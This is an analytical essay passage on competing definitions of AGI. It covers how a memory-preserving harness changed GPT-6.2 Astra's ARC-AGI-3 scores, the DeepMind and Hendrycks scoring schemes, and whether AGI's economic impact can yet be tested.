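The main difference is memory. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests. When the record gets too long, the software condenses it.

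OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, a co-author of the 2043 essay, write that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

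The table fits that account. With the adapter, Astra scores 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result without the adapter. With the standard harness, it does better with no reasoning effort than with a little, possibly because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps, but that is a guess.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first score used the adapter and the second used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. Critics also found it suspicious that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%.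 Both figures are in ARC Prize's table, at different effort settings, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the most flattering of several real results.

The right score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the adapter gives a fairer comparison between Astra and people, since the human testers didn't forget their plans after every move. It is also closer to what customers buy, because OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning, and any effect on the economy will come from those products.

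Even on the favourable version, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which the foundation calls a major milestone. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can learn, which is far broader than the one kind of game in the test.

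### Grading general intelligence

Two other definitions treat AGI as a matter of degree. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. They rated how well a system performs separately from whether it is narrow or general, so a chess program can be superhuman without being an AGI. They classed ChatGPT as an "emerging AGI" because it was at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

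Under this scheme, the AGI era began at the lowest level years before Astra. Astra's own level is unclear because the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to measure the people it is compared with. Astra will rank near the top if the tasks are mathematical, but much lower if they are freelance animation jobs.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is far more specific. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities, worth 10% each, and is based on a standard theory of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. The paper's many authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for language models.

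| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

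Fluent text was one of the first parts of AGI, under this definition, to be achieved. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading, writing and mathematics, the abilities nearest to text-based AGI, yet the agents of that autumn failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. A text-only model could score at most 80%, because vision and hearing make up the other 20%, so text-based AGI isn't AGI by this definition.

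The zero for storing memories is the most informative result. To earn those marks, a model would have to remember a correction from last week or the plot of a film it saw earlier, as any new employee does. Brockman regards the way a system remembers as a detail. He told Stratechery that letting models take notes in a scratchpad had worked far better than anyone expected, and that what matters is whether the system learns and adapts. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, since better record-keeping made up most of its shortfall. But remembering a puzzle for an hour is much easier than learning a client's habits over a year.

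Adding up the marks also hides gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets strength in one ability compensate for the absence of another. A model with perfect marks in nine of the ten abilities and no way to form new memories would score 90%, which suggests that it is nearly an AGI, even though it would be a very poor colleague.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their target human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. They don't offer their score as a forecast of economic effects. A well-educated adult can't do most jobs without training, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a system could do them.

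### The case that AGI came earlier

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, citing language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at one thing. He thinks the first large language models were general because there was no end to the things a person could ask them to do, even though they were bad at almost all of them.

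He also argues that text should be enough. Predicting the next word of a passage requires knowledge of its subject, whether chemistry or divorce, so a model that masters language has to learn much else too. Once a model can write, it can also use other programs for tasks it does badly, such as a calculator for arithmetic. This is probably the strongest argument for treating text as the route to general ability.

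One objection is that language and thought are separable in people. Some patients with brain damage lose the ability to speak but can still play chess and do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a model can learn everything people can do from text. Joscha Bach, who helped to found AGI research, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet, because it would learn better than people do from much less. That standard would rule out Astra as well, although an employer who needed a good accountant might not care how much text the system had been trained on.

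Another founder of the field, Ben Goertzel, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. That is an odd reason to deny that it is AGI, since doing everything Goertzel can do would satisfy most definitions. His better objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark.

By November the discussion had moved on to newer models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He asked it to find an open question in his field, entrepreneurship, and write a paper on it. The paper found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and that the extra companies didn't seem to produce much extra business. Mollick thought the research design was better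 than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

Mollick also asked the model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take twenty minutes of his time a month. The plan impressed him, but he stopped the experiment before the model could accept money from anyone. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the model could run the business, which is what would affect the economy. Mollick adds that his definition leaves out most jobs, since using a computer is usually only one part of them.

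OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, said that it surpassed top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but finds it poor at working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he collected was negative. If his assessment holds up, the model has improved further at what benchmarks measure but not at the skills a worker needs to do a job unsupervised.

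### What this does to the timing claim

The definitions give very different dates for the same event.

| Definition of AGI | Has any system met it? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, by 2023 |
| DeepMind's "emerging" level | Yes, by 2023 |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Only shown for one kind of game, in 2026 |
| Mollick: most experts' level at most computer tasks | "Almost", in November 2026 |
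| Hendrycks and colleagues: all ten abilities | Not by GPT-5, which scored 57% in 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work | Apparently not |

If AGI arrived by 2023, the world has had it for at least three years without a second industrial revolution. The two could still turn out to be close on a scale of decades, but anyone who expected upheaval within a year or two of AGI was wrong. However, most people who predicted that meant something like the charter's definition of AGI rather than the chatbots of 2023. If no system has met that definition, their prediction can't be tested yet.

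Brockman's own date, September 2026, is too recent to test much. By the end of November, Astra had been available for less than three months, barely enough time for a large firm to sign a contract for it. So even if Brockman is right about Astra, slow growth in 2026 is not evidence against the sufficiency claim, that text-based AGI would eventually bring about a transformation.

His suggestion that people will recognise the date in hindsight also makes it hard to test the theory that AGI transforms the economy. If world growth jumps in 2030, Astra will look like the beginning of AGI and the theory will look right. If growth is still 3% in 2036, the same people can keep the theory by saying that Astra was never really AGI. Slow growth can count against the theory only if they say now whether Astra is AGI.
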